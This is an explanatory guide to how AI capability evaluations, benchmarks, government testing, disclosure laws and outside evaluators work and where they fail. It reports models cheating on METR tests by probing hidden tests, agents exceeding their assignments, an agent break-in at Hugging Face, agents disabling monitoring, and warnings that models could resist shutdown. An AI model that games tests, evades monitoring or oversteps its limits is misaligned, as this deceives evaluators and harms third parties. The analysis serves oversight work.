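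Artificial Analysis runs a set of benchmarks itself and publishes their weighted average. The average is easy to understand, but the tests change, so only scores from the same version of the index are comparable. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70 on an average of ten benchmarks in late 2025. A year later, PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that the much newer Claude Fable 5.2 led the same index with 65. The top score was lower because Artificial Analysis had changed the index in between, most recently to version 4.3 in September 2026, not because models had got worse.

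### When models outgrow the tasks

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so the suite did little to limit the estimate from above. Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR put the model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. When the upper end of an interval is more than five times the estimate, the suite has probably become too easy for the model.

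METR has added longer tasks, but the human times for them are often estimates. The January 2026 suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, and METR had measured how long people took on only five of them (METR, 2026). None takes longer than 30 hours. METR's analysis in March found that about 80% of the experts' estimates were within a factor of four of the true time. The longest estimates are probably too long, because the extremes in noisy data tend to be exaggerated, and this would inflate the time horizons of the best models. METR's rough correction for the noise lowered the time horizon of Opus 4.6 by about a third, but the size of the error is very uncertain.

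The choice of curve also affects the estimated horizon. As an experiment, METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into successes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was now strictly better. Failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it falls to 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures the curve was steeper, which lowered the 50% horizon but nearly doubled the 80% horizon.

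A mistake in METR's software had a similar effect. The fitting procedure included a penalty for steep slopes, which made the curves too shallow and the horizons of strong models too long. METR removed the penalty on 3 March 2026, and recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%. The history of Opus 4.5 shows how much a published value can change while the model stays the same. The last row comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which uses METR's data file as it stood in October.

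| Estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original suite | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min |
| Time Horizon 1.1, January 2026 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Time Horizon 1.1 after the March correction | about 4.9 h | 2.7 h to 10.4 h |

All three estimates are well inside each other's intervals, so the revisions are no cause for concern. But they do show that a 10% longer horizon is not enough to call one model better than another.

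The trend over several years is more reliable than any single value. If every human time METR recorded were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, but the horizons would still double at the same rate. An error that affects only long tasks is more serious, because it changes the horizons of the latest models but not those of older ones. The METR author who listed the method's limitations credits a colleague with this objection and accepts that METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025.

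*How to game the METR plot* makes a related criticism. The original suite had only 14 tasks in the range of one to four hours, where the best models' horizons fell in 2025. The tasks' topics were public, so a company could have improved its models on exactly those topics, perhaps without meaning to.

A reader should also ask where a trend starts. In METR's January data, horizons doubled every 196 days when measured from 2019, every 131 days from 2023, and every 89 days from 2024. At these rates, horizons would grow by a factor of about 4, 7 or 17 in a year. Part of the steepening came from the new tasks, which lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%.

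By May 2026 METR was warning that its suite could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours. On 20 November, having added tasks that take people far longer than those in the old suite, it published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Relying on reporting by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the new horizon for GPT-6 Astra is about one working week and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. That is a tenfold increase in a year, slower than the 89-day figure but faster than the long-run trend.

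### When models cheat

In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one case Sol's trial submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests, and in another Sol extracted source code that described the expected answer.

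METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest, and none of the three rules is clearly right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. It might equally have cheated because it was stuck, in which case counting the attempt as a success would overstate its ability. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. The upper limit of 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, is a sign that almost no data was left to constrain the estimate.

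METR said that none of these figures was a robust measurement. It concluded from other evidence, including benchmark scores OpenAI had shared, that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. Anyone who quotes a horizon for Sol without naming the rule therefore leaves out the most important fact about it. For another model, a low rate of detected cheating would not fully establish that the measurement was reliable, because the model could have become better at hiding its cheating.

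### When the tasks are wrong

Benchmarks contain errors, and the harder the questions are, the fewer people can spot them. FrontierMath's problems typically take a specialist several hours to solve, and Epoch AI had mathematicians check them. But in a May 2026 notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, for a higher final count of 147 of the original 350, or 42%. On the corrected set, scores rose but the ranking of the models stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. This would make sense if the faulty answers had caused correct work by all the models to be marked wrong. Before the correction, the benchmark was a fair guide to which model was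 better, but it understated how good they all were. A rise from a score on the original set to one on the corrected set therefore isn't evidence of progress.

OpenAI found a different fault in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models repair real software and automatic tests check the result. Its February 2026 audit, which The Decoder described in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, examined 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. This percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that looked suspicious. The 138 problems were 27.6% of the benchmark, so at least 16% of all its problems were faulty. A model that solved every problem correctly could have lost up to 16 points because of these faults.

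The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Bad tests lower scores, while memorised answers raise them, and a reader can't tell from a score how much each fault affected it. OpenAI competes on this benchmark, so a second opinion was valuable. In September, Epoch also assessed SWE-bench Verified and rated it "Flawed".

That rating was part of an effort to audit benchmarks, which Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* in October. Epoch graded one of the next eight benchmarks it reviewed as verified and three as flawed. For the other four, too little information was public to reach a verdict. Eight benchmarks are too few to estimate how common flaws are across the field, but readers have good reason to look for an audit before relying on an unfamiliar benchmark.

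### Checkable tasks and real work

METR and Epoch rely mostly on tasks that a computer can mark. Companies can train their models on such tasks because a program can reward every correct answer. Models may therefore improve faster on benchmarks than in jobs where success is a matter of judgement.

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks differ so much from real work that its chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. The tasks involve no colleagues, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. He also argues that the human completion times came from a small, biased sample of people. METR acknowledges that its tasks are unrealistic, but this objection is much stronger against forecasts about jobs than against the narrower finding that models complete far longer programming tasks than they did two years ago.

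Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts of AI progress with data on how OpenAI's and Google's own staff use AI. From June to October 2026, the length of the tasks that OpenAI's models could complete in real work with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. These data are better evidence about work than any benchmark, though they come from the companies. Staff may also hand harder jobs to better models, which would hide some of the improvement.

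METR's November results support the same conclusion as Naam's. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarised a report by MIT Technology Review. Epoch tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, and concluded that the models could not yet automate the organisation.

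METR has also tried a measure without a pass mark. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a human and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy only below that budget. METR measured it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where human contributors put in roughly $2,500 worth of work for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. No model can reach a maximum score on this measure by answering every question, but the estimate of human costs is rough and the contest is only one task.

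Time horizons and the ECI agree closely. Ho and colleagues could account for 85% of the variation in (the logarithm of) models' time horizons from their capability scores. But if training on checkable tasks inflates one measure, it probably inflates the other, so by Goldman's reasoning about experts who agree, a rise in both is weaker evidence than two independent confirmations would be.

### Who pays for the test and who has the answers

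An organization that tests AI models can also depend on the companies that make them. Epoch did not disclose OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath until December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced o3's score of just over 25%. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems had not known about the funding. In January 2025 Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, admitted on the forum LessWrong that Epoch should have been more open, and explained that its contract had kept it from disclosing the funding earlier. OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, and had promised only verbally not to train on them.

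The released o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, lower than OpenAI had reported. The gap is weak evidence that OpenAI had trained on the answers. Such training would probably have raised the released model's score too, and OpenAI had probably tested a different version of o3. The affair did more to damage confidence in Epoch, because readers had judged OpenAI's score without knowing that OpenAI had paid for the test and could see the answers.

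Epoch now states on the benchmark's page that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, and links to a statement on conflicts of interest. Epoch also discloses that Google DeepMind, where some of the paper's authors work, paid for the research paper behind the ECI, although Epoch has full rights over the index. These interests remain, but readers can now allow for them.

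Epoch's newest mathematics benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), consists of 68 conjectures that no mathematician had settled as of August 2026, so no sponsor can have the answers in advance. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, so a computer can check the result, and every model gets the same budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%). A few weeks earlier, according to QbitAI, it had scored 97.6% on the corrected top tier of FrontierMath, which left it almost no room to improve.

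### Models that the measurers cannot reach

METR's public page covers only some of the models that have been released. In May 2026 it had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and METR warned readers not to treat the page as a complete record of the most capable models. Each evaluation takes at least a week or two, and METR's staff can't test every model. Its policy is to publish an estimate once a model is public and METR can stand behind the result. The ECI also leaves out some models, because Epoch needs scores on several benchmarks to place a model on the scale. Anthropic has its own version for internal use, but its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's (see the reference page *Epoch AI*).

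The dots on these charts mark when companies released their models, which may be months after training ended. If companies began to keep their best models private, the public trend would flatten even if internal progress continued at the same speed. If a company then released a model it had held back for half a year, the chart would show a sudden jump, even though no such jump had occurred inside the company.

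## What governments test for themselves and what companies must disclose by law

Government testers see some of the unreleased models missing from METR's and Epoch's public charts. The best-known testers are CAISI in the United States and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Neither can compel a company to hand over a model, and neither publishes everything it finds. Regulators, courts and securities laws can compel disclosure, but companies often disclose less than you would expect from those powers, and some of what they disclose never reaches the public.

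### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI has tested frontier models since November 2023. It obtains some of them before release by agreement with the developers, since no British law obliges a company to provide one. The agreements often leave little time before release, so AISI tests in tiers. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which it wrote before it changed its name from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, describes three:

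| Tier | Methods | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many subjects | A few days, or one to two weeks with checks and reporting |
| Standard | Manual work to bring out the model's abilities, new kinds of attack, some expert probing | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Full probing by specialists, sometimes trials with human volunteers | Several weeks |

A worrying result in one tier leads to tests in the next, so specialists may never look for a dangerous ability that the automated tests miss. AISI called it an open question how often this happens. When a company announces that AISI has tested its model, a reader should ask which tier the testing reached. AISI also considered the science too young for its tests to certify any model as safe, so a company can't fairly present them as certification.

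UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* combines two years of results from more than 30 systems, the latest from October 2025. AISI gave models from different developers the same tasks and usually repeated each task ten times. It wrote private sets of more than 280 questions each for biology and chemistry. It also ran experiments with people, which few outside testers can afford.

Some of the results need careful reading. UK AISI reports that models now exceed its expert baseline in biology by up to 60%. That figure is relative to the 38% that people with PhDs scored, so the best models scored about 61%, not 98%. In another study, non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory procedure for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Odds are not probabilities, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the AI group would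 have.

The length of hacking tasks that models can complete half the time rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour in mid-2025. AISI estimated that this length doubled about every eight months or faster. AISI borrowed METR's method and relied on experts' estimates of how long the tasks would take people, which is also a weakness of METR's longest tasks. But AISI used its own tasks, so its agreement with METR is some independent evidence about the direction of progress.

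The report is much less useful for checking one company's claims, because AISI chose not to compare named models or developers. For example, AISI says experts needed 40 times as much effort to defeat one model's safeguards as those of a model released six months earlier, but without naming either, so a customer can't use the finding to decide which to buy. But AISI found weaknesses in every system it tested, so readers can doubt any company that calls its safeguards unbreakable.

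In 2026, AISI's results on a named model reached the public. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, a September story in The Next Web, reported on a pre-release test of OpenAI's flagship. The test was simulated, and OpenAI's filters against hacking were off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment by tampering with software they relied on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs.

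This test required an unreleased model without its usual filters, so an outsider with an ordinary account could not have run it. The comparison with Sol showed that the newer model was also more likely to exceed its instructions, which readers could not have learned from OpenAI's benchmark table. The 29.2% figure is not an estimate of customers' risk, because they use the model with filters.

In May 2026, AISI also published a faster doubling time of about 4.2 months, but this was for METR's 80% time horizon. The earlier eight-month figure came from different tasks and a less strict success rate, so comparing the two doesn't show that progress in hacking has doubled in speed.

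### CAISI and the US government

CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it and shifted its focus to standards and national security. According to The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*, it has fewer than 200 staff and has completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that companies never released. Developers often give it versions with weaker safeguards so that it can test whether the models can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

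OpenAI and Anthropic have given CAISI early access to their models since 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to do the same after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. All five can withdraw at any time, and CAISI has no power to demand a model, subpoena records or stop a release.

The public has seen only a handful of the 40-odd evaluations, including joint reports with AISI on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, and a 2025 report on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The Next Web could write only that the evaluations "presumably identified capabilities" that informed policy. The total doesn't show how many of them found cause for concern.

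Government testers have classified knowledge and no product to sell, but governments have other interests. CAISI's DeepSeek report found that the Chinese models lagged behind American ones, which suited an administration that promotes American AI abroad. The finding may well be correct, but another country's institute would be a better source of confirmation.

Politics can also affect who does the testing. The White House pushed out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he was chosen to direct CAISI, reportedly because of his connection to the company. The administration was in a dispute with Anthropic at the time. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. This doesn't show that anyone altered a test result, but it gives readers a reason to prefer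 published methods and scores to an official's summary of them, especially when the government is in a dispute with the company concerned.

Like METR, government testers risk losing access if they embarrass a developer, so a critical government report is more persuasive than a favourable one.

### How the International AI Safety Report uses this evidence

Most governments have no institute that can test frontier models, and many of them rely instead on the *International AI Safety Report*. The report draws on published research, company documents and institutes' results, and includes no tests of its own. It describes how strong the evidence is on each question and notes where experts disagree. It doesn't recommend particular policies, which helps governments with opposing policies accept the same description of the facts.

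An official in a small country can therefore use the report to check whether a claim is widely accepted or comes from one laboratory. It is less useful for recent events, because the second edition came out in February 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in and GPT-6 Astra.

The report is also not fully independent of AISI, which provides its secretariat. UK AISI wrote in its early account of its methods that the interim edition had helped it decide which risks to test for. The report in turn draws on AISI's results. This is a sensible division of work, but if both name the same risk as critical, readers should not count them as two separate judgements.

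### What the law requires

Laws have required some disclosures since 2025. They differ most in who receives the information. The table lists the main duties of frontier developers. California and New York apply their fullest duties to companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

| Law | Whom it covers | What they must disclose, and to whom | What the public sees | From when |
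|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU | Technical documents to the EU's AI Office on request; for the most capable models, reports of serious incidents | A summary of the training content | August 2025; the European Commission can enforce it from August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Companies that sign it as a way to comply with the Act | A safety framework and a report on each of the most capable models, to the AI Office | Summaries, where needed to reduce risk | July 2025 |
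| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more duties for the largest | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Safety frameworks and reports on new models, with redactions | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Incident reports to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Safety frameworks, with redactions | January 2027; registration from November 2026 |
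| Illinois' SB 315 | Frontier developers | Incident reports and assessments of internal use, to the state | Probably little of the internal-use assessments, because of limits on sharing | Enacted by July 2026 |

SB 53 also covers statements that companies make voluntarily. It forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, unless they made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds. A company can therefore be fined for an executive's false reassurance about such a risk, but the fine is at most $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

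The European code calls for more detail than the American laws, including, in many cases, assessments by independent evaluators. But most of that detail goes to the AI Office, so European citizens benefit only if the office reads the reports competently and acts on them. Someone who wants to know how capable a model is will usually learn more from its system card.

### Which incidents a company must report

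Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the state laws may not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in.

California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" identically, with four categories. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over a billion dollars in damage. The break-in injured nobody. That leaves the fourth category, which has three conditions:

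1. The model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
2. It does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour.
3. The behaviour demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

On the first condition, the agents got around restrictions and used stolen information, but they may have just been trying every available route to the goal. In July the public did not know whether the agents had hidden their actions. The second condition was arguably met, because OpenAI had designed the evaluation to measure hacking skill within a closed environment, not to see whether agents would attack a real company. Arnold and Llerena consider the third the hardest to satisfy. An attack with limited financial damage falls far short of mass casualties, and almost any improvement in a model's abilities could increase the risk a little.

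All three conditions must hold, so a company can argue against reporting if any one of them is in doubt. New York's law had not taken effect in any case. Arnold and Llerena object that the definition reverses the proper order, because officials often need the facts a report is supposed to supply before they can tell whether a model deceived its developer.

The European code is clearer on this point. Its signatories, including OpenAI, agreed to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days, whether or not deception was involved. This requirement probably covers an attack by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the agents. It is less clear whether it covers the other model, which is unreleased, because the AI Act applies to models on the European market.

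Even a compulsory report may contain little, because the state laws require not much more than the date and a short summary. Early summaries can also be wrong. According to the first accounts of the break-in, the agents were trying to get the answers to their test, but METR concluded in August that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scoring worked. Arnold and Llerena list what a useful report would include, such as how hard the environment was to escape, what instructions the agents had, how long the company took to notice, and whether it had seen similar incidents before. These are also good questions for a reporter to ask.

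They also warn that a company has a reason to look less carefully for risks if it has to report only what it finds in a risk assessment and the law sets no minimum standard for that assessment. Their solutions include minimum requirements, regular reports on unreleased models and the option of combining incidents anonymously, so that companies don't suffer for searching thoroughly.

Until the laws change, the absence of an incident report is almost no evidence that a company has had no incidents.

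### Hearings, investigations and lawsuits

Legislators can question companies in public, and lying to the US Congress is a crime, so testimony is somewhat more reliable than an interview. It is most useful as a dated record of what a company claimed or promised, which a reader can compare with what the company did later. But witnesses can answer vaguely, and committee members rarely have the internal documents that would expose an evasion.

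Investigators can demand documents. On 30 September 2026 an official confirmed to Reuters that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The FTC usually keeps what it collects confidential while it investigates, so the public may learn nothing unless the agency brings a case or announces a settlement. An investigation is not evidence that a company broke the law.

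A lawsuit makes more information public, though at first only from one side. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that the case rests on public nuisance and unfair competition, areas of law much older and broader than the new rules for frontier developers.

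The complaint is a set of allegations that the state's lawyers wrote to win a case, and no court has tested them. Readers can still separate what the parties agree on from what they dispute. OpenAI accepts that its agents broke into Hugging Face and has called the attack a "warning shot", but it disputes the claim that it hides problems. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI company had found (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

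Much of the coverage cites the number 80, but reports differ on what it counts. In AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta calls the Hugging Face attack one of "80 known incidents". The Vanguard USA attributes two other versions to his office: "at least 80 cyber incidents" and at least 80 occasions on which OpenAI admitted losing control of agents during testing. The difference matters because an agent that ignores an instruction inside a closed test might count as a loss of control without having attacked anyone. Until OpenAI's records or the court establish what the 80 cases were, a careful reporter would write that the state alleges them and give the state's description.

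Bonta opened his investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena that month. According to a CyberScoop report quoted by The Vanguard USA, the complaint alleges that OpenAI replied with "just a smattering of publicly available information", company blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If this is accurate, OpenAI's silence is more suspicious than ordinary nondisclosure, because it plainly has records of the incidents and the state asked for them. But companies often dispute how much a subpoena covers and have legitimate reasons for some redactions, so the court may have to decide.

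Associated Press reports that Bonta also cited OpenAI's own disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This sounds closer to the fourth category of reportable incident than the Hugging Face attack did, though the catastrophic-risk condition would still apply.

Bonta has interests too, as an elected official with a prominent case, but his state has a financial interest in AI companies' success. The L.A. Times cites a finding that California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, which helped turn the state's deficit into a surplus. If the case continues, each side will be able to demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. The documents and testimony could become the best public evidence about OpenAI's testing, unless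 the judge seals them or the parties settle first.

### What Anthropic's prospectus adds

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Investors can sue over false statements in the prospectus and over material omissions that make it misleading, so it is one of the few documents in which selective disclosure is a serious legal risk. A system card carries no comparable liability to investors.

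Anthropic's IPO filing has been public since 26 October 2026, and anyone can read it free on the Securities and Exchange Commission's website. It has 335 pages, 93 of them on risks. Risks took up 38 of more than 250 pages in SpaceX's filing, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic warns that AI-assisted research could advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* adds that the company's models could resist shutdown, or pass on hard-to-detect flaws to their successors.

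These warnings are weaker evidence than they sound. A company lists everything that might go wrong because the list protects it if something does, and the finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News that long lists are common. Readers therefore can't infer much from "could" in a risk section about how likely Anthropic thinks an event is. Reporters who knew only ordinary prospectuses found these pages alarming, but the blogger Zvi complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the filing plays down the danger, mentions existential risk only briefly and is written to make Anthropic sound like a normal company.

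Statements about what has already happened are more informative. In an amended filing, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not always immediately recognised a significant acceleration in its model development, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, a summary of a TechCrunch report. The admission is against Anthropic's interest and fits METR's finding that the company's August risk report understated the acceleration. Anthropic also said that it might soon reach its own threshold for sharply accelerated AI-driven progress but had not found that any current model exceeds it, so a headline that mentioned only the first part would be misleading.

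The prospectus describes Anthropic's strategy but not how close the company is to achieving it, so it can't replace a technical report. In Zvi's reading, the core of the strategy is to use AI to build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails.

The financial figures are more reliable, but they also need interpretation. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic had a net loss of $23.29 billion in the third quarter. Most of this was an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares, and the operating loss was only $567 million. Anthropic had also committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. These commitments are strong evidence that Anthropic expects to need far more computing power, but they don't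 indicate whether the resulting models will be as good as it hopes.

The filing and the share sale also show who gains from good news about Anthropic. Amazon and Google each hold stakes worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, and AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC together bought $26 billion of shares privately, according to The Tech Portal. Readers should take the investment into account when an executive at one of these companies praises Claude's progress, even if that company also sells a competing model.

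## How to judge an outside evaluator working inside a company

The documents that courts and regulators extract from companies mostly concern past events. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators examine internal models and records while work was still under way. The companies set most of the terms, which vary so much that "independently evaluated" can mean a short test of a finished model or months of access to training records.

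### Why evaluators moved inside

OpenAI has let outside organisations test early versions of its models before release since GPT-4 in 2023. Evaluators usually reached the model through an API, which let their own computers send it tasks. They learned what the model did in tests, but little about how the company had trained it or how staff were using it. They often had little time, too. After testing OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, METR warned that pre-release testing alone was "not a sufficient risk management strategy", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*.

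Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists three weaknesses of testing only the finished model. A model can do harm while staff use it internally, long before release. The danger also depends on how the company monitors the model and responds to warnings, which nobody can examine through an API. And a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Apollo gains work and influence if companies accept this argument, but the Hugging Face break-in supports it, since the agents behind that attack were running inside OpenAI.

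METR tried two other arrangements before working inside a company. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR checked Anthropic's written argument that two of its models posed a very low risk of sabotage. METR saw the drafts with and without redactions, so it could judge whether the public version left out anything important. But it had to take many of the underlying facts on trust.

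METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered four companies as a whole and was not tied to a model release. Each company gave METR its most capable internal model, including its unedited reasoning, and non-public information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR could therefore study models that the public could not use, but it still depended on each company to answer its questions fully. METR could publish only the non-public facts that the companies approved.

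An embedded evaluator can follow up an answer by looking at the records behind it. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to OpenAI to study its internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI accompanied the researchers on site and gave them devices that never left the building, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Companies use such precautions because they worry that evaluators might take their secrets to rivals.

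### Seven questions about the terms

1. Who chose the evaluator and the subject?
2. Who pays, and does the evaluator do other business with the company?
3. What could the evaluator see, and could it ask for more?
4. Which employees could it interview?
5. Who may redact the report, and on what grounds?
6. May the evaluator disclose that there were redactions, and whether they affect its conclusions?
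7. What happens after an unfavourable finding?

The sixth question is the easiest to overlook. After the summer pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI had the right to redact the summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose any redactions, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI removed anything. METR's June test of GPT-5.6 Sol had a different restriction. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post, and METR disclosed this at the top of the page.

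The table applies the questions to two arrangements at Anthropic and to the four that OpenAI announced on 16 November 2026. In every case the company agreed to the evaluator, so the table begins with the subject of each evaluation. "Alignment" means whether a model does what its developer intends.

| Company and evaluator | Subject | Payment and other business | What the evaluator can see | Staff it can interview | Redaction and its disclosure | Who gets the findings |
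|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Pace of AI research at Anthropic | METR takes no payment | Internal data, including scores of unreleased models | METR interviewed employees; selection unclear | Anthropic may redact non-public information; METR may disclose this and its effect | The public |
| Anthropic and Accenture | How Anthropic builds and deploys models | Anthropic pays; the companies run a joint business group | As much as an employee, according to Anthropic | Staff in general, according to Anthropic | Unsettled | Unsettled |
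| OpenAI and Apollo | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Unclear | Material on agreed claims, models and periods | Employees whom OpenAI authorises | OpenAI may request redactions; Apollo may explain their effect | The public, in two reports |
| OpenAI and METR | Alignment in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; monitoring | METR takes no payment | Versions of the model, and training and monitoring records from that run | Unclear | OpenAI may redact confidential information; disclosure unclear | The public |
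| OpenAI and Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No payment; OpenAI covers computing costs | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts | Researchers whom OpenAI approves | OpenAI may request redactions; Transluce may disclose a meaningful effect | The public; a board committee gets the unredacted version |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Unclear | "Deep access" to models and systems | Unclear | OpenAI may redact confidential information; disclosure unclear | Mainly OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

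Accenture, a large consulting firm, has the clearest financial conflict. Anthropic pays for its work directly, and the two companies have had a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the evaluation, and a damaging report could hurt a partnership from which its parent company hopes to earn money. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own funds, and admits that the standards for access, reporting and funding are not settled.

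An evaluator that refuses payment from the companies whose models it tests, as METR does, still depends on them for access to unreleased models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as partnerships, and its tests of the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models as having no company involvement. METR could test the Chinese models without permission because their developers had published the weights. It can't do that with an unreleased OpenAI model, so losing the company's goodwill would end the work.

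Goodfire, which studies the computations inside models, has a less obvious conflict. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026), the blogger known as thezvi, cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence. But OpenAI says Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use it to make safety improvements, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks like contract work. The work may make models safer, but readers should not count it as an outside evaluation of OpenAI.

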